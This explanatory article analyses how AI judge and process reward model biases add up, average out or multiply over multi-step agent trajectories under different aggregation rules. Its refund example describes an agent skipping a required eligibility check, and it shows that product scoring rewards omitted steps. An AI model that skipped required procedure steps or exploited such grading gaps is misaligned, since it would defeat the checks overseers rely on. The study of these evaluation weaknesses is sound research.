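# How AI judge bias compounds over multi-step agent trajectories

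## AI judges, agent trajectories and the biases found on single responses

An AI judge is a language model that grades the output or behaviour of another AI model. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because older automatic scores, which mostly count the words an answer shares with a reference text, match human opinion poorly on open-ended tasks. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) reviews the practice and describes three common formats, in which a judge scores one output by itself, compares two outputs and picks the better one, or goes through a checklist of criteria. Researchers have found biases, meaning errors that lean the same way over many cases, in all three formats. They have mostly measured these biases on single responses, where the judge reads one question with one or two answers and returns a verdict.

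AI judges increasingly grade agents too. An agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions, such as searching files or calling other software, and reading the results. It leaves a long record instead of one answer. The biases measured on single answers may accumulate over that record, cancel out, or turn into other kinds of errors.

### One refund, graded three ways

Take a customer who asks an online shop for a refund. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk around requests of this sort, with seven software tools and a written procedure. For an eligible customer, a correct run has six steps:

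1. fetch the customer's record
2. look up the order
3. read the refund policy for the item
4. check that the order is eligible
5. issue the refund
6. reply to the customer

A *step* is one action or message from the agent together with the environment's response, such as the order lookup and the order details it returns. The full sequence of steps, ending in a result, is the *trajectory* or *episode*. Mohammadi writes it as τ = (g, s₀, …, s_T−1, a), where g is the customer's request, a is the final reply, and each of the T steps contains the agent's thought, its tool call and the observation the tool returned.

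Now suppose the agent skips the eligibility check and refunds the order anyway. The customer happens to be eligible, so the amount is right and the reply matches the correct run word for word. The software doesn't stop the agent because Mohammadi deliberately made the refund tool permissive, reasoning that a real payment system would also pay out.

An *outcome judge* grades only the final reply or result. In Mohammadi's set-up it reads the request and the reply, which are identical in the two runs, so it has no way to tell them apart. Inspecting the refund itself would not help either, since the same sum reached the same customer. A second option is to hand a judge the whole trajectory and ask for one verdict. The missing check is then there to find, provided the judge notices an absence among five other steps that look fine. The third option is a *step judge*, which grades each step of the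 trajectory. It should pass the lookup and the policy reading and fail the refund, because no eligibility check came before it. An *aggregation rule* then turns the step verdicts into one score for the episode. The rule can be as strict as "all steps must pass" or as forgiving as an average. (Mohammadi's own "step judge" falls between the second and third options: it reads the whole record, checks every step and returns one verdict plus the step at fault.)

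Some step judges are ordinary language models with grading instructions. Others are *process reward models* (PRMs), which developers train specifically to score individual steps and then use to select or train other models. A PRM might give the order lookup 0.95 and the unchecked refund 0.2. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts PRMs with outcome reward models, which score only final answers, and lists applications including mathematics, code, robotics and agents. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), a paper on step scores for agents, gives the usual reason for scoring steps, which is that an outcome model may reward a run full of errors as long as the final answer is right. Such a model could reward the run with the unchecked refund if the refund happened to be correct.

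### Counting a judge's mistakes

A judge can make two kinds of error. A *false pass* is a faulty step or failed episode that the judge approves, such as the unchecked refund. A *false fail* is a sound step or successful episode that the judge rejects, as when it objects to the policy reading in a correct run. Whether a verdict is an error depends on the standard used. Someone who cares only about where the money went would call approval of the unchecked refund correct, but Mohammadi labels the run faulty because the procedure requires the check.

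*Sensitivity* is the share of good items that a judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of bad items that it fails. For example, 100 refund runs might include 90 that follow the procedure and 10 that skip the check. A judge that passes 81 of the 90 and fails 4 of the 10 has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 40%. It makes nine false fails and six false passes.

Papers differ on which verdict they call "positive", so their tables are easy to misread. Mohammadi counts a flagged fault as a positive, so the "recall" in that work is specificity as just defined. Work on answer checking more often counts a valid output as a positive, which makes the true positive rate the same as sensitivity. All figures here follow the second convention, converted where the source uses the first.

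### Position and length

*Position bias* is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, typically first or second in a pair. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) measured it without human labels. It paired good reference answers with damaged copies, made for example by cutting sentences or corrupting numbers, and had the judge choose between the two in both orders. The judge was a single small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compressed to run on a personal computer. In English it picked the good answer seven percentage points more often when that answer came first. Yet it gave the same verdict in both orders on only 63% of pairs, so most of the reversals must have offset one another. That part of its error is closer to noise, which averages to zero, than to bias. Even the seven-point difference could be chance, because each language had only ten reference answers, from which 100 pairs were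 made. In Arabic and Swahili the judge slightly favoured the second answer.

Larger tests on newer models show that position bias has shrunk a great deal but has not disappeared everywhere. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the two answers in 439 prompts and counted the changed verdicts. They also sent the original prompts twice and subtracted the changes that repetition alone produced. After that subtraction, five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, changed between 1 and 6 verdicts per 100, compared with 21 for GPT-4o and 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. All eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text, also showed the bias, changing 8 to 24 verdicts per 100. These models cost about a thirty-seventh as much as a 2026 judge, so people who have to grade every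 step of a long episode may well choose them and reintroduce the bias.

Judges from the same company can differ widely in position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) audited 21 judges released up to the spring of 2026 and measured how far one position's win rate was from 0.5. The gap was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.125 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qwen 3 8B had the largest gap, 0.192, which means that one position won about 69% of the time. The two badly biased judges gave almost the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, so repeatability is not evidence of fairness.

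*Verbosity bias* is a preference for longer answers regardless of their quality. KC tested for it by padding the damaged copy with repeated sentences. The small Qwen judge preferred the padded version in 7.5% of English judgments (3 of 40) and 25% of Hindi ones. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length difference and verdict in any of their 21 judges (always below 0.011).

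A correlation near zero can hide two opposite reactions, though, and there are signs of both. Lukassen and colleagues padded answers with redundant phrases and told the judges to disregard length. Padding the worse answer changed almost nothing for the 2026 judges. Padding the better answer changed 10 to 19 verdicts per 100 beyond chance, because these judges penalise filler, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it. The direction also varies by model family. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a comparison of ways to reduce bias, found that a Llama judge tended to favour expanded answers and a Claude judge slightly disfavoured them. Measurements of verbosity bias therefore need to give its direction as well as its size for each judge.

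### Self-preference

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own model's output above what others think it deserves. It is hard to measure because a strong model may rank its own answer first when that answer is in fact the best. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, addressed this by holding the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight models each answered 620 questions from practising physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question with the models' names hidden. For every answer, the researchers took the average rank from the seven outside judges and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it.

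All eight judges favored their own answers. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other AI judges did, out of a possible seven. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the authors' names made the effect slightly smaller, which suggests that judges respond to a familiar style or way of reasoning more than to the label. Because the physicians' review was incomplete, these figures measure how far a judge departs from the other AI judges and provide little evidence of how medically accurate its rankings are.

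Estimates of self-preference also depend heavily on how it is measured. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other judges did, but it still ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. A study that used only scores would have concluded that the model underrates its own answers.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used a firmer standard, criteria that a program can check. They divided a judge's false-pass rate on its own outputs by its average false-pass rate on the outputs of unrelated models. The ratio is 1 if the judge is equally lenient to both and higher if it favors its own outputs. On an instruction-following test, most judges had ratios barely above 1, and the excess was statistically significant for only two of twelve. On code, GPT-5's ratio was 20. Because 97%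 of its verdicts there were correct, the ratio compares rare events, but its few false passes went disproportionately to its own programs.

### Leniency

*Leniency* is a judge's tendency to pass work it should fail. The clearest measurement comes from *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), in which 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. The same 14 models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Measured against those labels, most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback (sensitivity) but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback (specificity).

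This barely shows in overall accuracy. Only about 7.5% of the labelled feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would be right about 92.5% of the time. A judge with 96% sensitivity and 25% specificity would score slightly lower, at about 91%.

The share of items that a judge passes follows from a short formula. If g is the true share of good items, then

pass rate = g × sensitivity + (1 − g) × (1 − specificity).

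When g is 92.5%, the judge just described passes 94.4% of the feedback, which overstates the share of good items by about two points. When half the items are bad, the same judge passes 85.5%, an overstatement of more than 35 points. The size of the error caused by its leniency depends on how often the model under judgment fails, and that can differ a lot between a one-line answer and a difficult agent task.

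None of the judges in that study is newer than 2025, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was an exception. It caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but passed only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Newer results make it hard to call AI judges lenient in general. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten recent models a question, the correct answer and another model's attempt, and asked whether the attempt was right. Average accuracy was 96.5%. On the 124 items where judges nearly all agreed, however, every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a false pass, while every error by GPT-5.5 was a false fail. Longer, more detailed grading instructions made judges stricter, and the share of errors that were false passes fell from 81% to 52% across all items. The researchers took the correct label for most items from the judges' own consensus, so a mistake common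 to all ten would not show.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checkers for training, still finds an overall lean towards acceptance, though it includes one reward model that passed just 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of right ones. The lean reverses when models write a checking program and let it decide the verdict. In *VerifierBench* (2026), a test of such programs for agent tasks, checkers written by 19 models accepted 21% to 70% of good solutions (sensitivity) and rejected 79% to 96% of bad ones (specificity). The Singapore figures are therefore probably an unreliable guide to how a new judge will perform on a new task.

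### From one response to fifty steps

These errors matter because people act on the verdicts. Benchmark builders use judges to score and rank models, and Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference can shift a model's score by up to 10 points on HealthBench, a test of medical chat, which is enough to reorder a leaderboard. KC lists other uses, including collecting preference data, adversarial safety testing and quality checks in live products. Developers also filter candidate solutions with learned scorers, a practice that *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, traces to early work on mathematical reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the verdict becomes the reward, so a model learns to produce whatever the judge rates highly.

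For agents, each of these uses requires grading a trajectory, and there is no obvious way to predict the error on a trajectory from the size of a bias measured on single responses. Position bias in its strict form requires two answers to compare, so it does not apply when a judge reads one episode. Leniency does carry over, but its effect depends on how many of the agent's steps are faulty. If the agent and judge are the same model, the familiar style that seems to drive self-preference is present in every step, so in a fifty-step episode the error has fifty chances to recur in the same direction. A step judge returns fifty verdicts on such an episode, while an outcome judge returns one.

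## How step errors add up, average out or multiply

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute a well-known argument that language models are almost certain to make a mistake in a long text. They attribute it to a 2023 post by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and a paper by Nouha Dziri and colleagues. According to the argument, if a model gets each token (a word or part of a word) wrong with probability e, it gets n tokens in a row right with probability (1 − e)^n, which falls towards zero as n grows. At a 1% error rate, only about 37% of 100-token texts would be fully correct.

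The argument holds only if every step has the same error rate, errors at different steps are independent, and a single error spoils the whole result. When a judge grades an agent's steps, whether a single error spoils the result depends on the aggregation rule, which combines the step grades. Under most rules it does not, and the judge's errors then grow slowly, stay level or shrink.

### Bias and noise in one step score

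Write the judge's score for step t as

score_t = q_t + b + ε_t

where q_t is the true quality of the step. The constant b is the bias, the error that remains on average over many cases. The random error ε_t averages to zero and has a typical size (standard deviation) of σ. This is the noise. Assume for now that b is the same at every step and that the random errors are independent of one another.

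The examples below use a bias of b = 0.05 and a typical random error of σ = 0.2, on a scale from 0 (a useless step) to 1 (a perfect step). This judge is slightly lenient, but a single score wouldn't reveal it because the typical random error is four times the bias.

A judge's errors count as noise here if it scores some steps too high and others too low, so that the errors offset one another over an episode. This is true even if the judge gives a step the same wrong score every time, so asking it the same question twice does not separate bias from noise.

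The model also doesn't account for scores being limited to the range from 0 to 1. A judge can't overrate a step worth 0.98 by 0.05, so errors on very good steps tend to be underestimates. The formulas below are therefore most accurate for scores away from 0 and 1.

### Sums and means

The sum of T step scores has a total error of T·b plus the sum of the random errors. The biases add in full because they all have the same sign, while the random errors partly cancel. The variances of the random errors add, so their sum has a typical size of σ√T. Dividing the total error by T gives the error of the mean score, which has a bias of b and noise of σ/√T.

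| Steps | Bias of sum | Noise of sum | Bias of mean | Noise of mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.063 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 2.50 | 1.41 | 0.05 | 0.028 |

Under both rules, the ratio of bias to noise is b√T/σ. Bias exceeds noise once T is greater than (σ/b)², which is 16 steps for this judge. The error doesn't grow exponentially, because a scoring error at one step changes the total only by the size of that error.

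The mean can look more reliable than it is. A developer who averages fifty scores per episode will see very steady numbers, all about 0.05 too high. Averaging over more episodes makes the result steadier but no more accurate.

Averaging also hides single faults. Suppose one step in a fifty-step episode is faulty, with a true quality 0.6 below the others. The fault lowers the mean by 0.012, less than half the noise in the mean. In a ten-step episode, the same fault lowers the mean by 0.06, about as much as the noise. As episodes get longer, the effect of one fault shrinks with the length, but the noise shrinks only with its square root. The mean can therefore reveal an agent that is a bit careless throughout, but it will almost never reveal one skipped eligibility check in a long support session.

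### Comparing two trajectories

Developers often need only a ranking, and a constant bias can cancel out of a ranking. If two trajectories both have T steps, the bias adds the same T·b to each sum, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. That difference still contains noise with a standard deviation of σ√(2T), or 2.0 for two runs of fifty steps.

When two runs differ in length, the bias leaves an error of (T₁ − T₂)·b in the difference between their sums. If b = 0.05, a 50-step run gains 1.0 over a 30-step run. Using a sum at all is a bigger problem, because twenty extra steps that each deserve 0.9 add 18 points even with a perfect judge. Sums of positive scores therefore make sense only for runs of similar length. A mean avoids this problem, and a constant bias cancels from the difference between two means at any length.

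Real biases often vary. *CoLD* (2025) documents that PRMs score wordier steps higher than concise ones with the same content. Suppose the bias is 0.08 per step for a wordy agent and 0.03 for a terse one. Over fifty steps each, bias gives the wordy agent a lead of 2.5 in the sum and 0.05 in the mean, even though the trajectories are the same length. Self-preference has the same effect because it raises only one agent's scores. Bias also does not cancel when a developer compares a trajectory with a fixed pass mark.

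### The minimum turns noise into bias

Another common rule scores a trajectory by its worst step. The usual justification comes from mathematics, where one false step invalidates a proof. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) uses the minimum step score on this "weakest link" principle, even though the mean did slightly better in its tests.

If an unbiased judge scores T steps that all have true quality q, the true quality of the worst step is also q. But the lowest score goes to the step with the most negative random error, so it will nearly always be below q, and further below the more steps there are.

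If the random errors follow a normal distribution, the average shortfall is half the expected distance between the highest and lowest draws. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives that distance as 3.078σ for 10 draws and 4.498σ for 50. With σ = 0.2, a trajectory score that takes the minimum of unbiased step scores is therefore, on average, about 0.31 too low at 10 steps and 0.45 too low at 50.

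*Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) derives the effect from Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of curved functions, so it does not depend on the normal distribution. The bias shrinks as the estimates become less noisy. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) describes a training algorithm that exploits the effect by taking the minimum of several value estimates. Designers can control the direction of the bias by choosing how many estimates to use.

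Taking the minimum adds the judge's own bias to the result only once, however long the run is. With b = 0.05, the judge is slightly lenient on each step, but the 50-step run still scores about 0.40 too low. The shortfall grows slowly, and doubling the length from 50 to 100 steps adds only about 0.05. One bad error sets the result here, as the popular argument requires, but because the scores are graded, the result is only as wrong as that error.

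The shortfall is smaller when one step really is worse than the rest. If a 50-step run contains the faulty step from before, 0.6 below the others, the expected minimum is roughly 0.63 below the quality of the sound steps, against 0.45 for a run without the fault. The expected minimums of the two runs therefore differ by only about 0.18, although the true gap is 0.6. That difference is still larger than the noise in either minimum (about 0.09 for the clean run and 0.16 for the faulty one), while the same fault moved the mean by less than half its noise. The minimum is therefore better than the mean at detecting a single serious fault, though it is a poor measure of how good a trajectory is.

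Tests on mathematical solutions are consistent with this. In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024), taking the minimum step score worked much better than two kinds of average when the scores measured whether steps were valid. For redundancy scores, where high values are bad and the maximum is used instead of the minimum, averages worked slightly better. The paper's explanation is that the redundancy scores were less accurate and averaging reduced their noise.

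### Products and the reward for leaving steps out

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), an influential OpenAI study of process reward models (PRMs), defined a solution's score as the probability that every step is correct and computed it by multiplying the probabilities for the individual steps. Proportional errors build up in a product as additive errors do in a sum, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. If a judge rates every step 5% too low, the product for fifty steps is only 8% of what it should be (0.95^50), so the exponential argument does apply to this case. A judge has less room to rate steps too high, because no probability can exceed 1.

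Multiplying step scores puts long runs at a disadvantage, even when the doubt about each step is small and reasonable. Ten sound steps scored 0.98 each give a product of 0.82, and fifty give 0.36. Lightman and colleagues noted that the product was slightly biased against solutions with more steps, but this had little effect on their results. When the PRM picked one of 1,860 solutions to each test problem, 78.2% of its picks were correct using the product and 77.6% using the minimum step score. The minimum did better when they counted steps that labellers had marked "neutral" as bad.

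Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, calculates how deleting a step changes the product of the step scores. Deleting a step with score s multiplies the product by 1/s, so the product rises whenever s is below 1, even if the step was necessary. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 have a product of 0.454. Deleting the third step raises it to 0.648, a gain of 43%. The geometric mean, which is the T-th root of the product of T scores, gains only 5%. It rises only if the deleted step scored below the geometric mean.

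Multiplying step scores can also reward an agent for skipping the eligibility check before a refund. Six correct steps scored 0.95 each have a product of 0.74. If the agent skips the check and the judge doesn't detect the omission, the product of the remaining five scores is 0.77. A judge that does detect it will lower its score for the refund step, which may outweigh the gain.

Zheng tested how much this matters by deleting single steps from mathematical solutions, rescoring the shortened versions and placing them in pools of 32 candidates. In all 14 combinations of seven step scorers and two problem sets, the deletion changed the winning solution more often when solutions were ranked by the product of their step scores than by the geometric mean. The difference averaged 9.6 percentage points and ranged from under 1 point to 27. It was statistically significant in 11 of the combinations.

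The effect on accuracy was much smaller. In the original pools, with a PRM from the Qwen family, the two rules picked different solutions for 121 of 500 easier problems and 216 of 500 harder ones. Yet both got 447 of the easier problems right, and on the harder ones the product got 372 right and the geometric mean 369. For mathematics, the choice between these two rules therefore affects which solution is selected more than it affects whether the answer is correct. When every candidate has the same number of steps, the two rules produce the same ranking.

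Multiplying scores also assumes that each one judges only its own step. Some PRMs instead learn to predict the chance of reaching the right final answer from the current point. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) warns against multiplying these forecasts because they all concern the same event. Fifty forecasts of 0.9 multiply to 0.005, though the chance of success is still 0.9. In its tests, the last score alone worked best for these PRMs, while the product and the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on judgments of each step. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports a similar split. It also found that the product did well when scores were pooled across candidates with the same answer, and that the minimum did well when the single best-scoring candidate was chosen. In *Grounding the Score* (2026), which deals with questions about images,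 the geometric mean was the best or nearly the best of five rules. No rule was best in every test, and none of the tests used long agent episodes.

### When every step must pass

The strictest rule passes a trajectory only if the judge passes every step. Let a be the share of sound steps that the judge passes (its sensitivity) and f the share of faulty steps that it passes. With independent verdicts, a run of T steps, k of them faulty, passes with probability

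a^(T − k) · f^k

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports a = 95.36% and f = 69.34% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a small open PRM for mathematics. These rates give the following results.

| Steps | Clean run passes | Run with one faulty step passes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 69% | 26 points |
| 10 | 62% | 45% | 17 points |
| 20 | 39% | 28% | 11 points |
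| 40 | 15% | 11% | 4 points |

This grader is very lenient on single steps, where it catches fewer than a third of the faults, but harsh on 40-step trajectories, where it rejects 85% of the clean runs. Every sound step is another chance for a false fail, and one false fail is enough to reject the whole run. The popular argument about wrong tokens is almost the same, with wrong tokens in place of false fails. To pass 90% of clean 50-step runs, a judge would need a per-step sensitivity (the share of sound steps it passes) of about 99.8%.

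Leniency does not compound in this way, because the judge approves a bad run only if it misses every faulty step. With five faulty steps, the chance of missing all of them is 0.6934^5, or 0.16, and any false fails on sound steps make approval even less likely. Agrawal and colleagues warn that undeserved credit can accumulate over long chains. It can when step scores are added, but when one failed step fails the run, each extra faulty step gives the judge another chance to reject it.

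Agents' errors may well come in groups, which would help such a judge. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes how this happens in text generation, where everything a model writes after an error builds on text that contains it. An agent run with one early error may therefore contain several more.

Longer runs also make a fail verdict less informative. Suppose half of the runs are clean and half contain exactly one fault. Among the runs that fail, 59% are faulty at 10 steps but only 51% at 40, barely above the 50% share among all runs. Among the runs that pass, 58% are clean at every length.

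An overall rejection rate could easily hide this. At 40 steps, the judge rejects 89% of the runs with one fault, which looks like excellent specificity, but it flags the faulty step in only 31% of them. So in about two-thirds of the rejections, the judge objected only to steps that were fine.

Allowing a few flagged steps per run does not make this judge reliable. It flags an average of 1.86 steps in a clean 40-step run and 2.12 in a run with one fault, but the count varies by about 1.3 from run to run, so no cut-off can separate the two groups well. More accurate verdicts on each step can separate them. A judge that passed 99% of sound steps and 20% of faulty ones would pass 67% of clean 40-step runs and 14% of those with one fault.

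Arbuzov and colleagues attack the premise of a uniform error rate. In their model a small number k of "key" tokens carries most of the risk and the rest are nearly safe, so that

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

If k grows more slowly than n, the damage does too. The model was assembled from other studies and has not been fitted to a single benchmark. It describes writing text, but the same reasoning can apply to judging.

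Concentrating a judge's errors on a few steps does not by itself make clean runs more likely to pass. Suppose that all of the Qwen grader's false fails fall on five hard steps in a 40-step run. To keep the same average error rate, it must wrongly reject each of those steps 37% of the time, so a clean run passes only 10% of the time, compared with 15% if the errors were uniform. But if an 80-step run still has only five hard steps, a clean run still passes 10% of the time, compared with 2% if the errors were uniform.

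### Correlated verdicts

So far we have assumed that the random errors are independent. That is doubtful when the same judge gives fifty verdicts on one episode, all about the same task and agent. If the judge misunderstands the refund policy, for instance, it may misjudge every step that depends on the policy.

Suppose that the random errors of any two steps have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the mean is then σ²(1 + (T − 1)ρ)/T. Independent verdicts would give σ²/T, so the T correlated verdicts carry as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

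effective number of verdicts = T / (1 + (T − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.2, averaging fifty verdicts reduces noise only as much as averaging 4.6 independent ones. This equivalent number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 5 here, however long the episode is. The noise in the mean is 0.093, compared with 0.028 if the errors were independent, and the noise in the sum is 4.65, compared with 1.41. A developer who assumed independence would think the mean more than three times as precise as it is.

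Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish (1965) and applies it to panels of judges. Nine models graded the same items with an average error correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open models, which made them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate on the same kind of test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. These correlations are between different judges on one item. One judge's errors on successive steps could be more or less correlated, and the 0.2 used here is only an illustration.

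Correlation also makes part of the random error act like bias within an episode. Each random error can be split into a part that all steps of the episode share, with variance ρσ², and a part that is new at every step. Within one episode, the shared part behaves exactly like bias, growing in proportion to T in a sum and not shrinking in an average. In the example its typical size is 0.089, larger than the true bias of 0.05. But it takes a new value in each episode, so over a benchmark of 1,000 episodes it averages down to about 0.003, and nearly all of the remaining error is the bias b. The shared error therefore matters more for a decision about one episode, while b matters more for ranking agents on a large benchmark. When two single episodes are compared, their shared errors do not reliably cancel, even if the episodes are equally long, because each can have its own.

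The formula assumes that all pairs of verdicts are about equally correlated. Kohli checked this for the nine judges with a second method that does not need the assumption and got almost the same answer, 2.16 against 2.18. The assumption may be less safe for steps, since neighbouring steps probably have more in common than distant ones. How far the correlation extends then matters as well as how strong it is. If the correlation is 0.2 between neighbours and falls to a fifth of its value with each further step, fifty verdicts are worth about 34 independent ones, instead of the 4.6 the formula gives.

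The effective number applies to sums and means. Under an "all steps must pass" rule, correlation concentrates false fails in fewer episodes. For example, a judge might misread one episode in ten, failing 46.4% of the sound steps in those episodes and none elsewhere. Its average false-fail rate is 4.64%, the same as the Qwen grader's, but it passes 90% of clean 40-step runs, compared with 15% if its errors were independent. The exponential decay in the pass rate relied on independent errors, so it disappears when errors cluster this way.

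The same clustering makes leniency worse. If an agent skips the eligibility check on five refunds in one session, a judge that overlooks the first omission will probably overlook the other four. The chance of missing all five then rises from 0.16 towards 0.69, the chance of missing a single one. Clustering reduces the shortfall in the minimum only modestly, from 0.45 to 0.40 at ρ = 0.2 and fifty steps, because only the part of the error that is new at each step produces that shortfall.

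Errors can also grow faster when steps depend on each other than when they are independent. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that, in the older language models it studied, accumulated errors in generated text grew with the square of the text's length. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) suggests a possible reason: a model may recognise its earlier output as wrong and continue with more output like it. Both papers study models that generate text, but a judge that reads its own earlier verdicts could drift in a similar way. If its bias rose by 0.002 with every step, the bias of the summed scores would be 2.6 after 50 steps and 10.1 after 100. Averaging the scores stops a constant bias from growing with episode length, but with this rising bias the mean would still be twice as far off after 100 steps as after 50.

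## Biases of models that grade individual steps

The Qwen PRM in the examples above passes 95% of sound steps and 69% of faulty ones. Such lopsided errors probably come from the training labels, which are biased towards approval in several ways.

### Training on step labels

Developers train a PRM on solutions with a label on every step. For PRM800K, a widely used set of 800,000 such labels, Lightman and colleagues had people mark the steps of 75,000 mathematical solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The PRM reads a solution and predicts the label as a single token at the end of each step. Training raises the probability of the label the person chose. When the finished PRM grades a new solution, each step's score is the probability the PRM assigns to "positive".

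Agrawal and colleagues found that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are labeled correct, but only 14.2% of the solutions are. Part of the difference arises because a single mistake makes a whole solution incorrect. Two decisions by Lightman and colleagues probably explain much of the rest. They deliberately chose solutions with a wrong final answer but a high score from their current PRM, because these would improve it the most, and this kept the share of correct solutions low. They also trained only on steps up to the first mistake, so a solution that goes wrong at step 8 supplies seven positive labels and one negative.

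The standard training objective, cross-entropy, turns this tilt into lenient scores. For a step with score s, the loss is −log s if the step is correct and −log(1 − s) if it is faulty. Now take a group of steps that the model cannot tell apart, of which a share p is correct. The average loss over the group is

−p · log s − (1 − p) · log(1 − s)

which is smallest at s = p. With p = 0.731, the model learns to give every step in the group about 0.73, and a cut-off of 0.5 then passes them all. To score below 0.5, a step has to look at least 2.7 times as typical of faulty steps as of sound ones (0.731 divided by 0.269). A plausible mistake often won't. Agrawal and colleagues call the result overcrediting.

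A score of 0.73 is accurate as long as new steps come from the same mix as the training data, but it is biased when the process reward model (PRM) grades a model that makes mistakes more often.

Label imbalance is unlikely to be the whole cause, though. Agrawal and colleagues trained the Qwen grader further on matched pairs, each with one correct and one faulty step, so that the two labels were equally common. Training with cross-entropy loss lowered its false-pass rate only from 69.3% to 67.3%. The Qwen grader's developers had also generated its original labels automatically rather than taking them from PRM800K, and their method has its own biases (described below).

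### Lenient and strict graders

The same paper compares five graders on PRMBench, a test set of mathematical solutions with labelled faulty steps. The last column gives the difference between the shares of sound and faulty steps that each grader passes.

| Grader | Sound steps passed | Faulty steps caught | Gap in pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 26 points |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 17 points |
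| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% | 34 points |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 41 points |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% | 26 points |

GenPRM-7B errs in the opposite direction from the others, rejecting nearly half of all sound steps. Its gap is the same as the Qwen grader's, so the two are about equally good at telling sound steps from faulty ones and differ mainly in how readily they pass a step. A developer can change how readily a grader passes steps by moving the cut-off, but widening a small gap requires a better grader. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table is better evidence that both kinds of error exist than of how often current judges make them.

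The rates also depend on the test. In ProcessBench, another mathematical test set, a grader must find the first error in a solution or report that there is none. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* reports that the same Qwen grader located the first error in 72% of faulty solutions to school-level problems and about 55% of those to Olympiad-level ones. The figure on PRMBench may be lower partly because that test also counts redundant and circular steps as faults. The Qwen grader scored 52 on that part of the test and 71 on the part about soundness, so some of its apparent leniency is tolerance of needless steps.

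### Training on comparisons

Agrawal and colleagues propose a training method, PRISM, that replaces the separate labels with comparisons. Each training example has the beginning of a solution, a correct next step and an incorrect next step. The loss is

−log σ(r_correct − r_incorrect)

where r is the grader's score for each step and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two scores matters. If the correct step scores 0.85 and a subtly wrong one 0.80, cross-entropy treats the 0.80 as a large error and pushes it hard towards 0, although the wrong step may share most of its reasoning with the right one. The comparison loss merely widens the difference.

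PRM800K yielded only about 26,000 pairs of correct and incorrect next steps. The researchers made more by taking a later step from the same solution and using it as the incorrect next step. For example, a step that states the roots of a quadratic equation before simplifying it may give the right roots, but it comes too early. This brought the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels. Training then moved from easy pairs to hard ones, leaving out those in which the grader still ranked the incorrect step higher.

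PRISM lowered the false-pass rate on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%. Used alone, the comparison loss on 12,000 pairs lowered it only to 61%, and cross-entropy with the extra data only to 67%. False fails rose from 4.3% to 12.7%, but the gap between the pass rates of correct and incorrect steps widened from 26 to 40 points, so PRISM did more than make the grader stricter.

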